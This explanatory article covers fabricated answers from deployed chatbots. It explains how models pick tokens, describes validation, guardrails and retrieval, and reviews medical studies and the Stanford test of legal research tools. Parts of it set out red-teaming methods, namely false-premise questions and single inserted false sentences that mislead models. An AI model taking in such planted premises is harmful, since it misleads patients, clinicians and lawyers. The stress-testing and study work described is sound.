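# Reducing fabricated answers in deployed chatbots: validation, red teaming and the cost of leaving them out

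## Fabricated answers and where they can be stopped

A hallucination, or fabricated answer, is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. They write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in the support assistants on the websites of shops, airlines and public offices. Researchers used "hallucination" for machine translation errors before such chatbots existed, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023. Some people dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, and prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation".

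When a deployed chatbot gives a wrong refund deadline, the customer usually has no easy way to notice, because it reads exactly like a right one. The simplest remedy is to instruct the chatbot to be accurate. This reduces fabricated answers but does not eliminate them, so developers add other measures before, during and after the chatbot writes an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a customer asks a hypothetical furniture shop's chatbot "Can I still return a sofa after six weeks?", the model might begin its answer with "You can return it within". It then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.55 for "30", 0.20 for "14", 0.10 for "60" and tiny amounts for thousands of others, all adding up to 1. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation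 on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random; Dartmouth's *Keywords AI Literacy*, a university glossary, describes a constrained random selection from the calculated probabilities. A customer who asks twice may therefore read 30 days the first time and 14 the second.

The probabilities come from training. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the standard score that training tries to make small, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens it is

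loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

averaged over the training texts. Each term uses the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. A false sentence and a true one that are equally predictable get the same score.

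OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also notes that nobody labels the training sentences as true or false. It explains why models rarely misspell words and yet get facts wrong. With enough text, a model can learn the regular patterns of spelling. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce a plausible one. A particular shop's return period is much more like a pet's birthday than like spelling. Cleaner data would not remove the problem. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if every training text were correct.

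Always choosing the likeliest token does not guarantee a true answer. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) explain in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that the likeliest continuation can be false, and that each token then shapes the ones after it. If a biography starts with the wrong profession, the following sentences will tend to fit that profession. Lamba and colleagues expect a low "temperature", the setting that concentrates the choice on the likeliest tokens, to make confident errors worse. However, *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperature settings, so the setting may not matter much in either direction.

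The claim that nothing checks truth needs a qualification, because at least one model has something like an internal check, although it tracks familiarity. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a circuit in one of the company's models that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A separate signal for familiar names switches that circuit off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan triggers the signal, while the unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not. But the signal sometimes fires for a name that the model recognises and has no other information about, and the model then fabricates an answer.

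### Contradicting the world and straying from the documents

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, distinguishes factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (support from the documents the system supplied).

A customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot whether the Leeds branch opens on Sundays. The chatbot has no document to draw on, but replies that the branch opens at ten. This is a failure of factuality, because the branch is closed on Sundays.

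In one example of a faithfulness failure, the system gives the model a shop's returns page, which only sets a 30-day limit. The chatbot replies that the customer has 30 days and that the shop will collect the sofa for free, but nothing on the page supports free collection. The answer lacks what engineers call groundedness, which means that each statement has support in the documents supplied.

An answer can have one of these failures without the other. If the shop does collect sofas free of charge, the chatbot's statement is true but still ungrounded. "You have 30 days" would be grounded but false if the shop had cut its limit to 14 days last month and nobody had updated the page. A check against the documents would flag the true remark about collection and pass the false one about the deadline. Most automatic checks work from documents, so their reliability depends on whether those documents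 are correct.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use two older terms to divide unfaithful statements further. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that readers cannot verify from it. In their example of an addition, the model correctly said who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* but added a completion date that was not in the source text.

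### One question on its way through a chatbot

Several people have a chance to prevent a wrong answer before a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a sofa, starting with those at the company that trained the model. Training can encourage the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests of models discourage this by rewarding lucky guesses. A shop that rents its model from a large developer has little say in how it is trained.

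The shop controls the instructions, which the software places in front of every conversation. Prompt engineering means changing a model's behaviour only through the wording of its instructions, for example "Answer only from the shop's policies, and if they do not cover the question, tell the customer so." The model uses this instruction as more text from which to calculate probabilities, so it makes some continuations more likely but does not rule any out.

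Once the question arrives, the system can find relevant documents and give them to the model to answer from. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. With the returns page directly above the question, "30" becomes far more probable as the next token than it was from training alone. However, the search can fetch the wrong page, and the model can depart from the right one. When the model drafts its answer, a developer can have it work through the question in steps or attach a quotation from the page to each statement.

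Multi-step validation runs one or more separate checks on a drafted answer before the user sees it. For example, a second call to a model might compare every sentence with the returns page. A guardrail is a component outside the main model that blocks, rewrites or redirects an input or an answer. It can turn away a question about tax law before the model receives it, or hold back a draft that promises a refund.

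Any such checker has a recall, the share of wrong answers it catches, and a false alarm rate, the share of right answers it blocks. Both are needed because right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a checker has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4%. It catches 40 wrong drafts and lets 10 through. It also blocks 38 of the 950 right ones, so nearly half of the drafts it blocks are right.

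The timing of checks also matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of systems in which several models work in sequence, describes how an early error becomes harder to recognise as later steps build on it. A wrong number is easy to compare with a reference table but much harder to spot after another model has turned it into a paragraph of advice. The study therefore recommends checking between steps rather than once at the end, and the same reasoning probably applies to a support chatbot that retrieves, summarises and then replies.

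When a draft answer fails a check, the system can try again, send a plain refusal, or hand the conversation to an employee, who costs money and may not be available at night. A stricter checker rejects more drafts, so a shop that hands those conversations to employees will need to pay for more staff.

The shop can also take two measures outside the conversation. Before release, it can test the whole system, including by red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail so that the failures can be fixed. A common technique is the false premise, an invented detail placed in a question to see whether the model accepts it. For example, a tester might ask, "Does my Gold Comfort guarantee cover the return?" when the shop has never offered such a guarantee. After release, staff can monitor the system by reading complaints and samples of conversations. Since they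 cannot read every conversation, many companies use a model judge, a language model that grades answers, usually after the system has sent them. Grading at that point does not help a customer who has already read the wrong deadline, but the shop can learn from it that the returns page needs work.

Testing a model is different from testing the chatbot around it, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that the company runs its harmful-content evaluations on the model without its system-level safeguards, and continues to monitor the same categories after launch. A shop that buys the same model but leaves out the surrounding checks gets a different product.

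A 2026 survey by Lamba and colleagues sorts research on hallucinations into a grid. One side lists the stages at which a hallucination can originate: the data, the training, or inference, when the model produces an answer. The other lists cause, detection, mitigation and prevention. Detection finds a hallucination after it has occurred, mitigation improves or trims the output, and prevention changes the data or the training beforehand. Under this scheme, training a model to abstain is prevention, and a check that rewrites a draft combines detection with mitigation. Retrieval and prompt wording fit the definitions less well, since they act before a draft exists and don't change the training. The survey also has a fairly small base of 30 papers out of 157 candidates, with 58 dropped because the full text was unavailable.

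Alansari and Luqman's scheme is more useful for those measures. They sort mitigation methods by what the developer changes: the prompt, the retrieved material, the reasoning steps, or the model itself. They divide detection methods into five classes, based on whether the methods rely on retrieved evidence, the model's uncertainty, numerical representations of meaning, a trained classifier, or agreement among repeated answers. They conclude that no single approach removes hallucination completely and that combinations are the most promising.

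### Why published rates do not compare

There are many figures for how often chatbots fabricate answers, but comparing two of them is usually a mistake. Belikova and Rykov treat a hallucination rate as a property of the whole test setup, including the question, the evidence available and the unit of counting, rather than a fixed property of the model.

Hallucination tests measure different things. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests what a model can recall without documents or tools. The software company Vectara tests whether a model stays within the documents it receives, and GPT-5's hallucination rate on that test was 1.4%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. OpenAI's own figure for the standard version of GPT-5 was 9.6% of claims, but it came from real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, so the two figures can both be right. The wording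 of a question also affects the result. When *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models what an invented concept meant, they hallucinated 33.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% when it asked whether the concept existed. Some tests are also deliberately hard. The prompts in OpenAI's August 2026 update come from areas where its models are most likely to fail, and the company warns that the results do not reflect everyday use.

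The measured rate of fabrication also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot receives 125 questions in a day, declines 25 and answers 100. Each answer contains four claims, and 20 of the answers contain one false claim each.

| What the shop counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims among all claims | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 20 of 125 | 16% |
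| Wrong answers among answers given | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Wrong answers among all responses that were not correct | 20 of 45 | 44% |

The shop could truthfully advertise 5% while a competitor reported 20% for the same day, also truthfully. The gap depends on how the false claims are spread across answers. If all 20 were in five answers, the rate per answer would also be 5%.

Published error rates also depend on the unit counted. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the older model o3 had errors in 12.7% of its claims and at least one major error in 22.0% of its answers. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The gap can be much wider with a smaller unit. On one set of questions about images, *HalluWord* (2026) found hallucinations in 54.82% of answers but only 9.28% of words. *HalluHard* switches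 units within one benchmark, judging whole answers in coding and sampled claims elsewhere.

Abstentions cause the most confusion, partly because researchers disagree about what they are. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. A test that counts "I don't know" as a failure will penalise the behaviour a cautious shop wants.

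A test that counts declining to answer as harmless can favor models that decline too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but the hallucination rate was 30% for Llama and 58.67% for Gemma because Llama declined far more of the remaining questions. Other models in the same test declined about half of all questions, which keeps their hallucination rate down but leaves many users without an answer.

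The last row of the table is the definition of hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* uses for AA-Omniscience, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on this test. These add up to more than 100% because the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 40% of all questions.

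## A warning in the prompt: the Mount Sinai experiment

Hallucination rates are easier to compare within one experiment, where the questions and the counting method stay the same. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York measured how changing the prompt affects these rates. They gave six language models patient descriptions that each contained one invented medical detail, then ran the same descriptions with a warning in the prompt.

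### One invented detail per patient

The researchers created 300 fictional patient cases, called vignettes, which physicians validated. Each one mentioned a made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The cases had short and long versions with identical medical content. Six models answered each case under three conditions: standard settings, a warning added to the prompt, and temperature 0. This produced 5,400 answers.

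A false detail can end up in a real prompt by accident. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives the examples of a typo, a misheard symptom and an old error copied forward in a patient's record.

According to the same article, an answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or did not mention the detail. The last criterion is generous. If a doctor asks about a patient with an invented blood test and the answer skips the test, the doctor is not misled but still doesn't know that the test does not exist. The pass rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the models pointed out the mistake, and the actual rate may be much lower.

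The prompt included a one-line warning that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The warning did not identify the invented detail.

Under standard settings, the models accepted the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. The rate was highest for a model that Medical Economics calls Distilled-DeepSeek, at more than 80%, and lowest for OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 53%. The warning reduced the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve the results. The models were slightly more likely to hallucinate on short vignettes than on long ones.

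A patient description followed by a question looks like an exam question, where the details are normally real, so the most likely continuation is an interpretation of the test result. Even a vague warning that the information might be wrong makes "I am not familiar with this test" a more likely reply. But the warning adds no medical knowledge, and the model still has to distinguish the invented term from the real ones.

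Models have trouble spotting invented medical terms because real ones follow patterns. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about real drugs such as ampicillin, invented names with a real ending such as "dimicillin", and nonsense names such as "dimiglimto". The ending "-cillin" marks a class of antibiotics. Models were consistently more likely to treat dimicillin as a real drug than dimiglimto, and some even described "tablecillin" as a medicine. Two small models trained on medical text were among the most easily fooled. A plausible name for an invented test or syndrome probably fools models in much the same way.

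### Why temperature 0 made no difference

The probabilities of the possible next tokens depend on the model's raw scores, z, and on the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores. The formula does not work for T = 0, so at that setting software simply picks the most likely token every time.

If the furniture shop chatbot's probabilities of 0.55 for "30" days, 0.20 for "14" and 0.10 for "60" apply at temperature 1, they become about 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so at temperature 0 the chatbot always writes "30". This removes the occasional wrong answers if the shop's limit is 30 days, but if the limit is 14 days, the chatbot goes from being right one time in five to never being right.

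The "maximum response certainty" that Omar and colleagues attribute to temperature 0 is certainty about which words the model will choose, not about whether they are true. If the most likely reply to an invented blood test is a confident interpretation of it, the model will give that interpretation more often at temperature 0.

A low temperature is still useful for keeping wording consistent. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital bedside system that runs its language model at a temperature of 0.2 for this reason. Its designers added a filter that rejects any text containing a number that cannot be traced to the prompt, rather than relying on the low temperature to keep the text accurate.

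### What the warning was worth

The warning, a single sentence that added a few tokens to each request, reduced the average model's failures by a third, from 198 to 132 in 300 vignettes. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average reduction, although GPT-4o's failures fell by 57%. The combined failure rate of the other five models fell from about 69% to about 48%, a reduction of only about 30%.

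Even after a warning, the average model accepted the invented detail in 44% of cases. A hospital would not accept a safety check that fails this often as its only protection. A warning is easy enough to include by default, but a person or another safeguard has to catch the errors it doesn't prevent.

A buyer would also want to know how often the warning causes false alarms about real details. The experiment cannot show this because every vignette contained an invented one. Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 10,000 notes mention something that does not exist. At the average rates, the model accepts 33 of these without the warning and 22 with it, which is 11 fewer errors. If the warning also makes the model flag a genuine term in 1% of the other notes, doctors receive about 100 needless queries.

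This side effect may not be zero. Mo and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step made them more careful about invented drugs but slightly less likely to recognise real ones. A warning is a different instruction, but a similar trade-off seems likely.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that reminders also helped in a later Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompts contained unsafe clinical instructions, and the models had to choose between harmful and safe actions. Short reminders to verify or escalate such requests reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative fall of 39%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The task tests obedience more than knowledge, but the reduction is close to the one third found in the 2025 study.

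That experiment also repeated questions in groups of ten identical runs, producing more than 10 million outputs from 601 cases. The type of answer varied within about a fifth of the groups, and some groups included both safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tests a warning on a handful of cases, once each, could easily misjudge its effect.

### Which errors would change a treatment

Omar and colleagues count each invented detail that a model accepts as one failure, so an answer that mentions a non-existent sign in passing counts the same as one that recommends treatment because of it. The fall from 66% to 44% therefore doesn't show whether the warning removed the dangerous errors or mostly the trivial ones.

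An audit of answers about orthodontics suggests that this can make a large difference. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions to five models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty-five of the questions referred to something that did not exist, such as a bracket system, a measurement index or a reference. The models could not search and received no warning. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination. Allaf and Ozcan then sorted the errors by what might happen if a clinician acted on them.

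| Possible consequence | Example | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| A different treatment | A non-existent clinical protocol, described as real | 65 (13.0%) |
| Wasted time or money | Specifications of a non-existent bracket system | 98 (19.6%) |
| Harder to check | A reference that databases do not contain | 420 (84.0%) |

An answer can appear in more than one row. Most of the 89.8% comes from faulty references. In 78 answers, the only fault was a reference that the checking software had failed to look up because of a technical error. If those answers are not counted as faulty, the overall rate is 74.2%.

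The models also differ less when only the more severe errors are counted. Overall error rates ran from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, but rates for errors that could change a treatment ran only from 10% to 16%. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer, nearly half of which were not in the databases, while Claude gave 3.0, of which about 16% were missing. A clinic that chose a model by its overall rate would largely be choosing it for how it handles references. The models may still differ in safety, because 100 questions are too few to detect small differences reliably.

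Questions with an invented element accounted for most of the serious errors. Errors that could change a treatment appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to these questions (26.7%), against 5 of the 275 answers to the others (1.8%). Whether the invented element was the subject of the question or a detail in a realistic one made little difference. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rules, under which an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained an invented element.

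The seriousness of the errors also varied with the kind of invention. Answers to false premises contained an error that could change a treatment 70% of the time on questions about skull measurements and the mechanics of tooth movement, but never on questions about published cases and landmark studies. The scoring explains some of this difference, since it places invented protocols in the most serious category and invented studies in the least serious one.

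The 13% figure is the weakest part of the audit. Allaf and Ozcan defined the categories themselves, and no outside clinician rated the individual answers. When they tried other reasonable boundaries, the share of clinically serious answers ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%. They also asked each question only once, and they note that providers do not guarantee identical answers even at temperature 0. Their finding that the serious share stayed well below the overall rate under every definition they tried is more dependable.

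The audit's software flagged 53 answers for numbers without a verified source. The two orthodontists judged nine of them wrong, 36 acceptable and eight impossible to decide. An automatic guardrail that blocked every unsourced number would therefore have stopped four answers judged acceptable for each one judged wrong.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. In the closest repetition of the 2025 experiment, the same group inserted one fabricated detail into clinical cases and gave them to GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt reduced the rate to 7.67% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4o.

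The newer model was therefore more likely to accept fabrications without a warning, but adding one reduced its errors much more. A hospital that upgraded without adding a warning could have seen more fabrications accepted than before. With a warning, about one case in 13 would still have failed. This result comes from only one model, though, and some of the improvement may be due to the wording of the mitigation prompt, if that also changed.

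Tests on 2026 models have moved from invented terms to false statements that use real terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* summarises a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that covered more than a million prompts and nine models. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". The models frequently repeated such advice when it appeared in professional-sounding notes. The milk recommendation contains no invented terms, so a model that had learned to spot non-existent tests and drugs would have no basis for flagging it.

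In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a false statement changes a model's answer. They took multiple-choice medical questions and added one sentence supporting a wrong option. Across 11 model configurations, 51.5% of previously correct answers became wrong. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, even though Gemini had scored slightly better on the original questions. The most effective sentences claimed the authority of a guideline, a discharge note or a standard procedure, and succeeded 69.5% of the time.

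Some of those changed answers may have been reasonable. Clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases after the sentence was added. The figures are also not comparable with the 66% and 44% from 2025, because they count changed answers rather than accepted inventions and the models received no warning. Direct evidence on how far rates have moved is limited to GPT-5. For 2026 models, the related tests show that a single false sentence can still mislead some of the strongest in a large share of cases.

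Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true sentence supporting the correct option, along with false sentences supporting all the others. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and the stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. The false sentences contradicted one another, which may have made them less convincing. Even so, the models did much better when the prompt contained the right information, which a general warning cannot supply.

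## Retrieval: the Stanford test of legal research tools

Retrieval supplies the missing information by searching a set of documents when a user asks a question. Legal publishers have promoted it heavily because lawyers need current law and a source for every claim, and some have advertised the results as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these publishers' research tools. The tools hallucinated less often than a model without retrieval, but still did so in at least one answer in six.

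### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, because a whole database would not fit into a prompt. A split in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. If the furniture shop's 30-day limit ends one passage and "Clearance sofas are not returnable" begins the next, a search may fetch only the first.

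The software then indexes the passages. A keyword index records which passages contain each word. A semantic index uses a model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If the shop changes its returns page and nobody updates the index, the chatbot will keep answering from the old page.

When a question arrives, a semantic search turns it into an embedding too, q, and compares it with the embedding of each passage, d:

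similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. For the question about returning a sofa after six weeks, the returns passage might score 0.82, one about sofa delivery 0.74 and one about sofa covers 0.71. The software ranks the passages and keeps the top few. Some systems use a second, slower model to reorder the best candidates.

A high score means the texts are similar, but the passage may not answer the question. The search also returns its top few passages even when none is relevant, unless the developer sets a minimum score. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short text used the word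 "judge" nine times.

Finally, the software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer with citations. The right passage may be missing if there are too few, and the model may draw on an irrelevant one if there are too many. The model can also misread a passage, add something from its training, or attach a citation to the wrong sentence.

These errors accumulate. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model answers correctly from it 90% of the time. Only 81% of questions then get a correct answer based on the right passage. For the 10% where the search fails, the result depends on whether the system declines to answer or guesses.

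Most of these steps are harder in law. The answer to a legal question may be spread over several judgments, and a passage that matches the question closely may come from the wrong state or decade. Lawyers also still need cases that later courts have overruled, so a legal database can't delete them the way a shop can delete its old returns page.

### The claims and the test

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in AI-Assisted Research, a tool on its Westlaw platform. Magesh and colleagues found no published evidence for these claims.

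The Stanford researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagreed or had overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

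Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance that the company's own lawyers wrote. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably raised its error rate and so made retrieval look somewhat better.

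The researchers graded every answer by hand. An accurate answer was correct and cited sources that supported it. An incomplete answer was either a refusal or a correct statement without a source. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. This standard is stricter than checking an answer against the documents supplied, because an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case still counts as hallucinated. An additional grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

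| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | about 21% | about 44% | about 45% |
| Average length in words, leaving out refusals | 219 | 350 | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, a higher rate than any of the three products. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it left most questions without a full answer. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw answered, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Only Lexis+ AI combined a low hallucination rate with a high share of useful answers.

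Westlaw's answers were also longer, so each had more chances to contain an error. If errors occurred evenly throughout the text, Westlaw answers cut to the length of Lexis+ AI's would contain an error about 30% of the time instead of 44%. Length would then explain more than half, but not all, of the gap between the two products.

Accuracy was highest on the questions with a false premise, which is surprising after the Mount Sinai results. One reason may be that a search can find a case that contradicts the premise, whereas a model given only an invented blood test has nothing to check it against. The grading also helped, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct only on these questions.

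### A real case that does not support the claim

One answer from Lexis+ AI described a new Missouri law that made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, a real Missouri Supreme Court decision about that law, but did not mention that the court had struck the law down.

The search had found a highly relevant document. The description of the law came from the background section of the judgment and accurately stated what the legislature had passed. Either the model received only that section, or it also received the ruling and did not use it. An outsider cannot tell which, because Lexis+ AI lists the documents it retrieves but not the exact text that the model receives. If the model received only the background, the answer would probably have passed an automatic check against the supplied text.

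A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for its name. But a search for *Byrd* finds a real case from the right state about the right law, and many people would stop there. To catch the error, the lawyer has to read the judgment as far as the ruling. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary, suggests that such citations may be more harmful than invented cases, because users may trust an answer that seems well sourced.

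Signals meant to help the reader can make this worse. In another answer, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, and marked it with a positive symbol because no court had overturned it. But the answer used *Reynolds* only for its description of *Casey*, an older ruling that the US Supreme Court had overturned. Westlaw sometimes repeated statements from overruled cases without citing them, perhaps because a filter removed citations to cases with a warning flag. The reader then had no link to check for the claims most likely to be false.

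Lawyers have met the same problem at work. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court faulted a lawyer whose briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the lawyer had used CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

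Checking that a citation exists would miss all of those errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the source supports the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of a case.

### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right product to test. Stanford answered that the company had denied several requests for access to that product. Both statements appear in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticized the study for quoting the "nearly zero" remark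 without explaining that it referred to the product the researchers had not tested.

These were reasonable objections to the first version. Thomson Reuters then provided access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, also objected that the test included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He reported accuracy of about 90% in internal tests on typical questions, and said the product's home page had always warned of occasional inaccuracies. LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower error rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. It explained that "linked" meant that the user could open the reference and review it, which is a much narrower promise than it sounds and one that *Byrd* would satisfy.

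Magesh and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, not to estimate the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors could measure. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research for those. They also found hallucinations in every category, including ordinary bar exam questions.

A law firm should therefore not assume that a third of its own Westlaw answers were wrong in 2024. But the objection doesn't justify the advertising, because even Thomson Reuters' internal figure leaves about one answer in ten inaccurate, and the company did not publish the data behind it. Dahn's later article, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), makes the stronger point that the debate had neglected how much harm the errors do. The Stanford grades don't separate a minor slip from a reversed ruling, much as the medical experiment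 counted every fabrication the models accepted equally.

### Where rates stand now

Both companies have since replaced or upgraded these products, so the 2024 rates are out of date, and no independent study seems to have updated them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the most direct later comparison, covered ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. Thomson Reuters runs its own tests instead. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes one in which attorneys reviewed 50 complex tasks.

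Vals AI collected answers to 200 US legal questions in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing which product wrote each one. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80%. Legal databases helped more with the quality of sources, where the legal products scored six points higher on average. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, against 74–78% for the AI products, partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for.

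These scores can include partial credit, so 80% accuracy does not mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. The test was also more favorable to vendors than the Stanford one in some ways. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, and vendors could withdraw before publication. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points.

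*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured hallucinations directly. The study combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer failed if it contained any claim the evidence did not support. The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, failed on 20.1% of the GDPR questions and 8.3% of the civil code questions. The worst, which used a small Llama model, failed on nearly half of the GDPR questions.

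Most of the failed answers contained only one unsupported claim. With keyword search, GPT-5's GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each, and on average 1.5% of them were unsupported.

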